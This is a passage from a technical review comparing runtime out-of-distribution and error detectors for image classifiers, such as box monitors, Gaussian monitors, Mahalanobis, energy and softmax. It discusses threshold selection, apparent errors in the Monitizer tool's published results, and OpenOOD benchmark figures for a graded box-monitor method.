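Choosing a threshold also requires a way to compare thresholds. Dang and colleagues started with the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 cases the threshold with the highest F1 rejected every image in the test. This can happen when errors are common. Suppose 70 of 100 predictions are wrong. A monitor that flags everything is useless, but it has a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.82. A monitor that catches 49 of the 70 errors and flags only 3 of the 30 correct predictions has a lower F1 of 0.80.

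They tried two remedies. The first was to repeat images of the rarer kind, so that errors and correct predictions were closer to balanced, and then use F1. The second was to use the g-mean instead:

g-mean = √(share of errors flagged × share of correct predictions accepted)

The monitor that flags everything accepts no correct predictions, so its g-mean is 0. The other monitor's g-mean is √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.79. Running all 864 cases with both remedies produced 1,728 outcomes. Using balanced F1 generally caught more errors, while using the g-mean raised fewer false alarms.

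Thresholds performed best when chosen using only the actual threat. Using all nine threats made them worse, and statistically no different from thresholds chosen using only the other eight. One threat among nine has little influence on where the threshold falls.

Generic threats gave better thresholds than familiar images alone with balanced F1, but worse ones with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better version of each approach. Familiar images with the g-mean scored better on g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1. They recommend using familiar images with the g-mean, the simpler approach, to engineers who don't know which threats to expect.

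They also tested the common rule of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. It raised fewer false alarms than the g-mean rule but caught fewer errors, whichever images they used. Which rule is better for a system depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

The study compares ways of choosing thresholds, not the detectors themselves. Its statistical tests pool results from all four detectors, and the paper doesn't rank the detectors or print their scores for each threat, though Dang and colleagues released their raw results. The paper is therefore not evidence that boxes are better or worse than Mahalanobis, softmax or energy.

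### Why generic threats can mislead

Dang and colleagues explain their results using the case of a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet under FGSM attack. They picked it because the detector separated errors from correct predictions fairly well but the choice of threshold made an unusually large difference. About a quarter of the predictions in this test were wrong.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Rule | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
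|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar and FGSM | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and eight other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and FGSM | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and eight other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The AUROC was 84.8% in all six rows because they used the same detector and test images. In a batch of 1,000 images, the first threshold would miss about 7 errors and flag about 340 correct predictions. The last would miss about 97 errors and flag about 120 correct predictions.

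When the threshold data included FGSM images, their scores closely matched those in the test, so the chosen threshold was close to the best one. With familiar images alone, the scores of the errors were too close to those of the correct predictions, and the threshold was too low. The effect was limited because FGSM images look very much like the originals. A threat that changed the images more might have made familiar data less useful for setting the threshold.

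The eight other threats spread the scores in both directions. Some attacks fool the network while barely changing the image, so the errors they cause have low suspicion scores. The F1 rule gives weight to catching these errors, so it lowered the threshold, which caused false alarms. Other changes make an image look unusual without causing an error, so some correct predictions have high scores. The g-mean rule gives weight to accepting these predictions, and it raised the threshold so far that the detector missed 39% of the errors in the test.

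Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower group of threats, chosen through a safety analysis of the particular system, might work better, but they didn't test this.

### Thresholds that AUROC doesn't reveal

A high AUROC means that a detector ranks its targets well within one test. It doesn't mean that the same threshold will work in the next test. Suppose a detector gives ordinary images suspicion scores between 0 and 2, and the network classifies all of them correctly. Two kinds of altered image produce these scores:

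| Altered images | Score if the network is right | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Blurred | 5 to 6 | 7 to 8 |

In one test of ordinary and brightened images and another of ordinary and blurred images, every error scores higher than every correct prediction, so both AUROCs are 100%. But a threshold of 2.5, which is perfect for brightened images, flags every correctly classified blurred image. A threshold of 6.5, which is perfect for blurred images, misses every error on brightened ones. An engineer who doesn't know which change will occur can't choose a threshold that works for both, and the AUROC figures don't reflect this problem.

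Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real images. In their test of ODIN, the threshold set on familiar CIFAR-10 images missed about half of the SVHN house numbers, while one fitted to the house numbers gave 18.5% misses and 18.5% false alarms. A third threshold, chosen using CIFAR-100 images as examples of novelty, performed similarly to the fitted one on the house numbers, with 17.0% misses and 19.6% false alarms. But it also gave 19.6% false alarms in the Tiny ImageNet test, where a fitted threshold would have given only 4.7%.

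As a remedy, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They scale the scores to run from 0 to 1, average the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds in that range, and take the mean of the two averages. A lower AUTC is better. A wide gap between the scores of familiar and novel images lowers the AUTC, because many thresholds then work well.

However, AUTC can give a better score to the detector that performs worse at the chosen threshold. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had an AUTC of 33.6%, worse than the 26.4% of SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. Yet with 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4.3% of the novel images and SNGP missed 14.1%. Stretching or compressing the scale of the scores also changes AUTC, even when the ranking of the images, and so every decision the detector could make, stays the same. Humblot-Renaux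 and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend also reporting false alarms and misses at one fixed threshold shared by all test sets.

The boundary of a box monitor with fixed boxes comes from the training data, so its published miss rate doesn't depend on a threshold chosen after testing. But the layer, the number of clusters and any enlargement of the boxes still affect how many images it flags. Using the test images to choose these settings would give the box monitor the same unfair advantage as a fitted threshold.

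A graded box monitor needs a threshold, like any other scoring detector. An engineer can enlarge the boxes until they reject only, say, 5% of held-out correct predictions, but the miss rate will depend on the threat. If most errors under blur lie outside boxes enlarged by 50%, while errors under changed brightness lie just outside the original boxes, a 20% enlargement will catch most of the blur errors but miss the brightness errors.

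Dang and colleagues applied threshold selection to the box monitor, with three boxes, but didn't define a graded score for it. If the monitor gave only a yes/no verdict, a threshold could only keep that verdict, flag every input or accept every input. The four sets of images used to choose thresholds would then often have produced identical results for the box monitor, and the differences between the sets would come mainly from the other three detectors.

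## Tests that tune every detector in one tool

In many of the comparisons so far, one detector had settings chosen for the data while the others kept fixed thresholds. Azeem and colleagues built an open-source tool, Monitizer, so that engineers can tune and test many detectors in the same way. According to the paper, it includes 19 detectors, 9 datasets and 15 trained networks. The detectors include the box and Gaussian monitors, softmax confidence, energy and two forms of the Mahalanobis score, but no activation-pattern monitor.

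Some of the published results appear to contain errors, and the tuning often failed to find good settings. A few comparisons, mainly between the Gaussian monitor and the energy detector, remain valid despite these problems.

### How Monitizer tunes a detector

In Monitizer, the user chooses a network, a set of familiar images, a kind of novelty to detect, and the minimum share of familiar images the detector must accept. Monitizer tries settings on validation images, keeps those that detect the most novel images while still accepting at least that share of familiar ones, and tests the tuned detector on separate images. It can draw settings at random, go through an evenly spaced grid, or use gradient descent, which adjusts the settings step by step in the direction that improves the result.

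Monitizer's *Implemented Monitors* lists different settings for each detector, including a threshold and a temperature for energy, the layers and thresholds for the Gaussian monitor, and the layers and a clustering threshold for the box monitor. The tool doesn't adjust an enlargement factor for the boxes, so the search can't gradually trade false alarms against misses for this monitor.

Monitizer creates seven kinds of novel image by distorting familiar ones: two kinds of noise, colour inversion, and changes in contrast, brightness, sharpness and orientation. It also computes FGSM attacks against the network. The remaining novel images come from other datasets, which can accidentally include a known class. For example, Azeem and colleagues found a truck in a traffic-sign image. A CIFAR-10 network that labels this image "truck" is right, so they say such images shouldn't count as novel.

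The test sets differ greatly in size. Precision figures from a sample run in Monitizer's *Output* documentation imply 10,000 distorted digits of each kind but only 100 images from each of the other datasets. With 100 images, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Four detectors tuned to catch photographs

In their main example, Azeem and colleagues tuned four detectors for an MNIST network to flag CIFAR-10 photographs, while requiring each detector to accept at least 70% of ordinary digits. The table shows the share of each kind of image that the detectors flagged. The number in brackets is that share minus the detector's false-alarm rate, in percentage points, calculated before rounding. A detector that flagged images at random would have a difference of about zero.

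| Images | Box | Energy | Gaussian | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits accepted | 90.95% | 96.73% | 71.13% | 83.10% |
| Ordinary digits flagged (false alarms) | 9.05% | 3.27% | 28.87% | 16.90% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0% (−9) | 17% (+14) | 99% (+70) | 2% (−15) |
| Textures | 0% (−9) | 23% (+20) | 99% (+70) | 1% (−16) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2% (−7) | 38% (+35) | 93% (+64) | 0% (−17) |
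| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1% (−8) | 51% (+48) | 91% (+62) | 14% (−3) |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 1% (−8) | 31% (+28) | 91% (+62) | 15% (−2) |
| Inverted digits | 0% (−9) | 0% (−3) | 100% (+71) | 0% (−17) |
| Gaussian noise | 9% (0) | 8% (+5) | 29% (0) | 19% (+2) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 9% (0) | 7% (+3) | 38% (+9) | 18% (+2) |
| Blur | 10% (+1) | 6% (+2) | 20% (−9) | 18% (+1) |
| Changed contrast | 8% (−1) | 2% (−1) | 43% (+14) | 17.6% (+1) |
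| Changed brightness | 8% (−1) | 2% (−1) | 38% (+9) | 17% (+1) |
| Rotated digits | 8% (−1) | 8% (+4) | 42% (+13) | 20% (+3) |
| FGSM attack | 16% (+7) | 63% (+60) | 76% (+47) | 13% (−4) |

The Gaussian monitor flags the largest share in every row, and Azeem and colleagues write that it excels across all the kinds of novelty. But it also flags 29% of ordinary digits, so its 29% detection of Gaussian noise is no better than chance. It flags blurred digits less often than ordinary ones. It does much better on images from other datasets, which it flags 62 to 70 percentage points more often than ordinary digits.

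The box monitor does little better or worse than random on noise, blur and the other mild distortions. On photographs, textures and inverted digits it is worse than random, because it flags none of them but flags 9% of ordinary digits. These results conflict with the original box experiments and the *SENA* test, in which box monitors on MNIST networks detected many novel images.

They also conflict with the Gaussian monitor's result. Photographs and inverted digits push so many neurons out of their usual ranges that this monitor flags nearly all of these images. Boxes tight enough to exclude 9% of ordinary digits are unlikely to contain every one of them.

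One possible explanation is that the evaluation swapped the box monitor's "accept" and "flag" verdicts. With the verdicts swapped back, the monitor would flag all the photographs, textures and inverted digits, 99% of the clothing and Japanese characters, and 91% of ordinary digits. Boxes around very small clusters would produce this pattern. ODIN's results are similar, but the figures alone can't prove a swap in either case. Until someone checks the box monitor's code, its results are weak evidence about how well boxes work.

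### How the search affected the results

A detector that raised alarms at random on 30% of all images would meet the 70% requirement and catch about 30% of the photographs. After the search, Energy caught 17%, ODIN 2% and the box monitor none, so three of the four detectors did worse than random alarms on the task they were tuned for.

Azeem and colleagues tuned all four detectors by random search but don't say how many settings they tried. The default configuration in Monitizer's *Developer Manual* tries only one. With so few attempts, a detector's result depends heavily on which settings the search draws.

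The documentation's examples for energy show how much the threshold matters. They use an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons. The detector's score is the energy with its sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have high scores, and the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold.

| Threshold | Ordinary digits accepted | Digits with Gaussian noise flagged | Rotated digits flagged |
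|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 7.3 | 97.9% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| 8.4 | 96.2% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| 12.4 | 85.9% | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| 15.0 | 72.7% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| 19.1 | 43.2% | 74.6% | 70.9% |

The first five rows come from a run in which Monitizer gave different weights to catching noise and catching rotation. With all the weight on noise, it chose the threshold of 3.0, which caught almost no noisy digits, but with only a quarter of the weight on noise, it chose 15.0, which caught half of them. The last row comes from another run, in which Monitizer tried two thresholds and kept one that accepted 43% of ordinary digits, below the default minimum of 70%.

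The row for 15.0 allows a fairer comparison with the tuned Gaussian monitor because the false-alarm rates are close, at 27.3% for energy and 28.9% for the Gaussian monitor. Energy flagged 51% of the digits with Gaussian noise and 48% of the rotated digits, while the Gaussian monitor flagged 29% and 42%. The small differences for energy in the main table therefore come mostly from its strict threshold. This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same network and distortion strength, which is likely because Monitizer supplies both.

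At a threshold of 19.1, the energy detector wrongly flagged 57% of ordinary digits but caught only 84% of the photographs and 81% of the clothing. The Gaussian monitor caught 99% and 91% with about half as many false alarms, so its advantage on these images is not due only to the choice of threshold.

### Tuning for another kind of novelty

Azeem and colleagues also tuned the four detectors to catch Japanese characters instead of photographs, again with a minimum acceptance of 70%. They published the results as a chart and described the main differences:

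- The Gaussian monitor beat energy on Japanese characters, clothing and inverted digits, and it also accepted more ordinary digits.
- Energy beat the Gaussian monitor on both kinds of noise, blur and rotation.
- The box monitor flagged more noisy and distorted digits than the other three, except inverted ones.
- ODIN accepted more ordinary digits than the others but caught fewer novel images of almost every kind.

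The Gaussian monitor clearly beat energy on characters, clothing and inverted digits, because it caught more of them while raising fewer false alarms. The box monitor's lead on noise could simply be the result of more false alarms. It had been close to random on noise when Azeem and colleagues tuned it for photographs, so its results depend strongly on the settings.

Energy and ODIN used grid search for tuning this time, while the Gaussian monitor still used random search. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the change in search method as well as the new target.

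On a CIFAR-10 network, Azeem and colleagues tuned the detectors to catch blurred images. Energy did better than the Gaussian monitor on six kinds of novelty and worse on four. ODIN did worse than both on every kind. The box monitor produced no results because it ran out of memory.

Clustering on an early layer of a large network is a likely cause of the memory failure. The first layer of VGG11, one of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the tool, produces 65,536 values per image, so all 50,000 training images take up about 13 GB before the clustering makes any copies. The boxes themselves can't have needed that much memory, since Henzinger and colleagues built theirs for CIFAR-10 on a laptop. The failure therefore probably comes from this implementation or the choice of layers, and an engineer could avoid it by monitoring only layers near the output.

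The experiments took 105 to 2,198 seconds on MNIST and 142 to 16,805 seconds on CIFAR-10. Even the longest took less than five hours, so Azeem and colleagues could have run a more thorough search, at least on MNIST.

### Reversed scores in the AUROC table

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it should avoid the problems of the search. Azeem and colleagues published a table of AUROC figures for an MNIST network, which omits the box monitor. The figures vary widely, and they conclude that the detectors have barely any behaviour in common. But several columns look as if the tool had ranked the images backwards.

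The clearest case is the largest-logit detector, called MaxLogit in the tool, which scores each input by its highest logit. On Japanese characters its AUROC is 18%, while softmax confidence and energy both have 82%. The largest logit and energy should give similar results because, with ten classes,

0 ≤ log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − maxⱼ zⱼ ≤ log 10 ≈ 2.3

The two scores therefore differ by at most 2.3 on any image. The thresholds in the energy examples range from 3 to 19, so a difference that small should rarely change which of two images scores higher, and the two AUROCs should be nearly equal. Instead, they add up to 99% or 100% for all twelve kinds of novelty, as happens when two detectors rank the images almost identically but one has its sign reversed.

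The Gaussian monitor's column has the same problem. Its published AUROC on inverted digits is 0%, yet the tuned version flagged all of them while accepting 71% of ordinary digits, which requires an AUROC of at least 71%. The table compares the published figures with the Gaussian monitor's figures after reversing its ranking, which means subtracting each from 100.

| Novel images | Softmax | Energy | Largest logit, published | Gaussian, published | Gaussian, reversed |
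|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78 | 75 | 25 | 6 | 94 |
| House numbers | 89 | 91 | 9 | 6 | 94 |
| Clothing | 81 | 78 | 22 | 14 | 86 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 82 | 18 | 16 | 84 |
| Inverted digits | 56 | 21 | 79 | 0 | 100 |
| Changed contrast | 46 | 41 | 59 | 44 | 56 |
| Changed brightness | 47 | 43 | 56 | 46 | 54 |
| Rotated digits | 62 | 61 | 39 | 43 | 57 |
| Gaussian noise | 61 | 65 | 35 | 48 | 52 |
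| Salt-and-pepper noise | 57 | 59 | 41 | 45 | 55 |
| Blur | 60 | 64 | 36 | 53 | 47 |
| FGSM attack | 92 | 94 | 6 | 21 | 79 |

The reversed figures agree with the tuned Gaussian monitor's results. That monitor did clearly better than random on the kinds of novelty where the reversed figures are above 52%, no better than random on Gaussian noise, and worse than random on blur, where the reversed figure is 47%. Entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads probability across the classes, also looks reversed, because its AUROC is 18% on Japanese characters and 22% on photographs. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC is only 2% on photographs, so its score is probably reversed too.

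An AUROC below 50% can also be a real failure. Energy's AUROC is 21% on inverted digits, and in the documentation's sample run it flagged only 12% of them while flagging 57% of ordinary digits. Inversion turns the black background white, which makes most of the input values much larger. If the logits grow as a result, energy will score the image as especially familiar. The Gaussian monitor can still flag the image because inversion pushes neuron values outside their usual ranges.

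The energy column appears to have the correct sign, because joining the six points in the threshold table above gives an area under the curve of about 64% for Gaussian noise, close to the published 65%.

The documentation suggests how a reversal could have happened. The paper describes a detector that flags scores below a threshold. The Monitizer manual's example for new detectors returns "scores > self.threshold", while Monitizer's energy function gives high scores to familiar inputs. Other software, such as pytorch-ood, uses the opposite sign. Its *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* defines the score as minus the largest logit, so high values are suspicious. A developer who combined code from the two conventions could easily reverse a detector.

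The reversal is still an inference from the numbers, and the manual doesn't include the code for the largest-logit detector. The reproduction package, *Artifact for Paper* (2024), contains the source code and scripts for the experiments, so a researcher could test the inference by changing the sign and rerunning the experiments.

If the inference is correct, the Gaussian monitor beats both softmax and energy on seven of the twelve kinds of novelty. Its largest leads are on inverted digits and photographs. Its two-point lead on Japanese characters is too small to mean much with 100 images. Softmax and energy do better on noise, blur, rotation and FGSM attacks. These results contradict the expectation that severe damage to an image would favour monitors that check each neuron's range, at least for noise of this strength.

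The Gaussian monitor is not a box monitor, so its results can't replace the missing figures for the box monitor. Like the box monitor, it originally had no single threshold to vary in Monitizer, but the tool's source code now lists a version called "gauss-one" among the detectors with an AUROC.

### A Mahalanobis score that depended on the processor

The AUROC table also includes the original Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues and a later variant that adjusts the distance to make near-OOD inputs easier to detect. Both did very well when Azeem and colleagues ran them on a graphics processor (GPU) but poorly on an ordinary processor (CPU).

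| Novel images | Original, GPU | Original, CPU | Variant, GPU | Variant, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 46 | 100 | 47 |
| Japanese characters | 98 | 53 | 97 | 50 |
| Inverted digits | 100 | 12 | 100 | 12 |
| Gaussian noise | 62 | 55 | 66 | 55 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 75 | 51 | 70 | 52 |
| Blur | 28 | 54 | 54 | 55 |

Azeem and colleagues traced the difference to rounding. The two processors gave neuron values that differed by up to one part in a million, and a standard function for estimating the covariance matrix returned very different results from the two sets of values.

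A covariance is an average of products, so a tiny change in the neuron values should barely alter it. The instability more likely arises when the detector inverts the covariance matrix. Suppose the features have a variance of only 0.000001 in one direction. The inverse then multiplies squared deviations in that direction by a million. If a rounding error raises the variance to 0.000002, the multiplier falls to 500,000. When a network has many such directions, they can dominate the distance and change the ranking of the images. Neurons that are almost always off, or that duplicate each other, produce such directions.

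A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix, which limits the size of the multipliers. Box and Gaussian monitors never invert a matrix, so they have the practical advantage of not needing this step, which accuracy figures don't measure.

Mahalanobis's GPU results for photographs and Japanese characters are the best of any detector in Azeem and colleagues' table, but we can't conclude from them that it beats the other detectors. Two processors given nearly identical inputs should rank the images almost identically, so at least one set of results doesn't reflect the method itself. The developers seem to have replaced the code since then. Monitizer's module list includes old versions of both Mahalanobis detectors, while its current list of detectors with an AUROC includes only the new ones.

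### Combining Gaussian ranges with clusters

Hashemi and colleagues adapted Monitizer for their 2024 comparison of the Gaussian monitor, its clustered version and the Mahalanobis distance. They set the same limit on false alarms for all three, which avoids the unequal false-alarm rates of the tuned examples.

The clustered version combines the Gaussian monitor's ranges with the box monitor's clusters. At runtime, it finds the clusters closest to the new input and raises an alarm if too few neurons are inside their ranges.

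Clusters help when a class has several typical patterns. Hashemi and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons whose training vectors form separate groups. The older Gaussian monitor accepts the point (2, 4) because each value is ordinary for its neuron. No group lies near that point, so the combined monitor flags it.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the combined monitor caught more errors than the older Gaussian monitor in all eleven tests. Hashemi and colleagues report an improvement of at least 10%. In percentage points, the improvement was 8.8 under changed brightness and between 10.9 and 20.6 in the other ten tests.

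The choice of layer, and whether the monitor reads it before or after the ReLU, mattered as much as clustering. For each layer, the table shows the share of errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the combined monitor caught with the best number of clusters.

| Layer | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer (128 neurons) | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| Last hidden layer (64 neurons) | 21.7% | 1.6% |

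The ReLU probably discards useful information, because it turns both slightly negative and strongly negative values into zero. The older monitor, which used the second-to-last layer after the ReLU and had no clusters, caught 10.8% of these errors. The combined monitor caught only 3.3% at that layer, so clustering doesn't help in every layer.

Random alarms at the permitted rate would have caught 10%. The monitor may have raised fewer false alarms than allowed, because its threshold is a whole number of neurons and can't always give exactly 90% acceptance.

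Hashemi and colleagues also tried monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class:

| Neurons monitored in the last hidden layer | Errors caught on ordinary images | Errors caught under salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| 48 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| 32 | 20.1% | 17.4% |
| 16 | 19.6% | 22.9% |

The monitor kept most of its performance with a quarter of the neurons and needed far less computation. But detection didn't fall steadily as Hashemi and colleagues removed neurons. Under salt-and-pepper noise, leaving out the 16 least influential neurons halved detection, while leaving out 48 had much less effect. Small changes to the monitor can therefore shift the results by ten points or more.

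This makes the combined monitor's lead over the Mahalanobis distance on salt-and-pepper noise less convincing. The Mahalanobis detector caught 15.6% of those errors, less than the combined monitor caught with all 64 neurons but more than it caught with 48. The Mahalanobis detector's 18-point lead on traffic signs is large enough to be meaningful even if that set has only 100 images. With that few images, the gaps of three points on textures and five on CIFAR-100 objects would be too small to be meaningful.

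Clustering brought smaller gains on a traffic-sign network trained on GTSRB. The combined monitor caught 63% of Chinese traffic signs, which resemble the German signs in GTSRB, compared with 49% for the older monitor. The two were almost equal on salt-and-pepper noise, at 80.4% and 80.2%, and both caught 97.3% of the errors on changed contrast. Hashemi and colleagues give no Mahalanobis results for this network, and no softmax or energy results for either network, although Monitizer includes the softmax and energy detectors.

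## Tests on the shared OpenOOD benchmark

Monitizer's poor results for box monitors may reflect a software error, and its AUROC table omits them. OpenOOD, by Zhang and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because it tests all detectors on the same trained networks and its main measure, AUROC, doesn't require tuning a threshold. In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues published OpenOOD results for a graded box monitor called Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, which did far better than the box monitors in Monitizer.

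### Frozen networks and fixed test sets

The networks in OpenOOD are frozen, so a detector can read their internal values but can't change their weights. Detectors for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) read a ResNet-18. Those for ImageNet-1K, with all thousand classes, read the larger ResNet-50. The novel images are also fixed:

| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
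|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside ImageNet-1K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Such overlap may have distorted the 2019 test by Henriksson and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also reserved separate novel images for tuning, which for the CIFAR networks are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test.

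All the novel sets show new classes, so the standard benchmark doesn't test blurred or darkened pictures of known classes. The harder full-spectrum version includes such pictures and counts them as familiar, but Yahiaoui and colleagues report results only on the standard version.

OpenOOD treats novel images as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel ones.

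### How the boxes produce a score

A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies one small filter at every position in the image and produces a grid of values. Recording limits for every value in every grid would take a lot of storage, and shifting an object by a few pixels would change many of the values. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore summarise each channel with three numbers, computed before the ReLU:

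- the fraction of positions where the value is above zero
- the lowest value
- the highest value

They add the features from the last layer before the output and rescale everything except the fractions to remove differences in overall size. They use the last two convolutional layers for the CIFAR networks and only the last one for the ImageNet networks. For ResNet-18, whose last two convolutional layers have 512 channels each, this gives 3,584 variables per image.

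The next step is to cluster the training images of each class, using only the fractions. Two images are close if the same channels are active over similar shares of the picture. The clustering method, complete linkage, measures the distance between two clusters by the two members that are farthest apart, which favours compact groups. For a network without convolutional layers, Yahiaoui and colleagues propose comparing on/off strings by Hamming distance instead, so that activation patterns determine the groups and boxes describe them.

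Each cluster gets a box over all 3,584 variables. Boxes built from about 70 images are too tight for a strict accept-or-reject rule, so the method computes one of two scores instead. The exceedance count is the number of variables outside their limits, and the exceedance distance is the total amount by which they fall outside. The method uses the lowest score among the predicted class's boxes.

The two scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose a box has three variables, each with limits of 0 and 1. The input (1.1, 1.2, 0.5) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.3, while (0.5, 0.5, 3.0) has a count of 1 and a distance of 2. The enlargement factor of Henzinger and colleagues depends only on the worst neuron, but both scores add up deviations across all the variables. They can therefore detect an input with many variables slightly outside their limits.

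The last step is optional and uses the softmax output. If Aₖ(x) is the box score for class k and pₖ(x) is the probability that the network gives that class, the weighted score is

A(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · Aₖ(x)

Suppose an input exceeds 3 limits in the best box of class A and 40 in the best box of class B. If the network gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, the weighted count is 3.4. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the count rises to 19.7, although the features are no further from class A's box. The weighted score therefore combines a box monitor with a softmax detector.

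On CIFAR-100, building the monitor took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the training images through the network and 14 on clustering. Scoring the whole test set without the weighting added 0.8 seconds to the network's own 4 seconds. The weighted version compares each image with the boxes of every class, not just the predicted one, so it needs more computation, especially with a thousand classes.

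The boxes take less space than a nearest-neighbour detector, which stores the training features and measures the distance to the closest ones. The saving depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, 700 boxes require about 5 million stored numbers, while a nearest-neighbour detector requires 25.6 million to store 512 features for each of the 50,000 training images. For CIFAR-100, 2,200 boxes require about 15.8 million, while a Mahalanobis detector requires only about 0.3 million.

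### Far-OOD results

The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the far-OOD sets. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, which reduces the influence of features that don't distinguish the classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 91.21 | 79.77 | 90.86 | 89.47 |
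| Mahalanobis | 89.72 | 69.39 | 74.72 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.20 | 82.92 | 88.06 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.96 | 82.40 | 93.16 | 90.18 |
| Box distance | 95.15 | 87.26 | 91.35 | 91.20 |
| Weighted box distance | 95.08 | 87.55 | 95.07 | 95.13 |
| Best method without boxes | 93.48 (ViM) | 82.92 (relative Mahalanobis) | 93.98 (SCALE) | 96.53 (SCALE) |

ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. SCALE multiplies the features by a factor that depends on how concentrated they are in a few neurons and then computes the energy.

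The weighted box distance beats softmax, energy and both Mahalanobis detectors on all four datasets. When each detector is set to catch 95% of the far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, the weighted boxes wrongly flag 18% of the familiar images, softmax flags 32% and energy flags 42%. Energy does worse than softmax on this measure, although its AUROC is slightly higher.

The weighted boxes' advantage over softmax varies with the kind of image. On CIFAR-100, they lead by 15 points on textures (92.73 to 77.32) and 12 points on house numbers (90.88 to 78.42). On the Places365 scenes they lead by only 2 points (81.65 to 79.22), and relative Mahalanobis beats both at 83.40. Textures and digits differ from CIFAR photographs in their basic patterns as well as their subjects, while scenes look more like ordinary photographs.

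The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis does much worse than the original experiments suggested. Lee and colleagues' fully refined detector caught 96% of the house numbers with a CIFAR-10 network. In OpenOOD, the multi-layer version has an AUROC of only 66.56% on the same pair of datasets, although it reaches 99.17% on MNIST. The two tests used different networks, and tuning on test samples may also have inflated the original figure.

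### Near-OOD results

The boxes lose most of their advantage when the new classes resemble the known ones:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 | 75.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 80.15 | 82.57 | 76.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 |
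| Box distance | 90.70 | 77.34 | 79.93 | 74.31 |
| Weighted box distance | 90.76 | 80.26 | 84.09 | 77.90 |
| Best method without boxes | 90.64 (nearest neighbours) | 81.31 (GEN) | 84.84 (SCALE) | 81.36 (SCALE) |

GEN measures how evenly the softmax output spreads probability over the most likely classes. On CIFAR-10, the weighted boxes score 0.12 points higher than nearest neighbours, but their score varies by about 0.45 points between training runs, so the two are effectively tied. On CIFAR-100, the weighted boxes tie with softmax, and energy scores slightly higher than both.

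None of these detectors would be practical for catching nearly all near-OOD images on ImageNet-1K. When set to catch 95% of them, the weighted box distance wrongly flags 68% of the familiar images, and even SCALE flags 60%.

### Boxes, extra layers and softmax weighting

The weighted score differs from nearest neighbours in three ways at once: it uses boxes, more layers and the softmax output. The ablations by Yahiaoui and colleagues, in which they leave out parts of the method, allow a rough separation for the exceedance count:

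| Version | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.96 | 90.64 | 82.40 | 80.18 |
| Boxes on the last features only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Boxes with two convolutional layers added | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| The same with softmax weighting | 94.50 | 90.74 | 88.65 | 79.96 |

When boxes and nearest neighbours monitor the same layer, they perform about equally. On that layer the boxes perform much better than plain Mahalanobis, which scores 69.39 on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. However, the boxes use rescaled features and plain Mahalanobis does not, so part of this gap may come from the rescaling rather than the shape of the accepted region.

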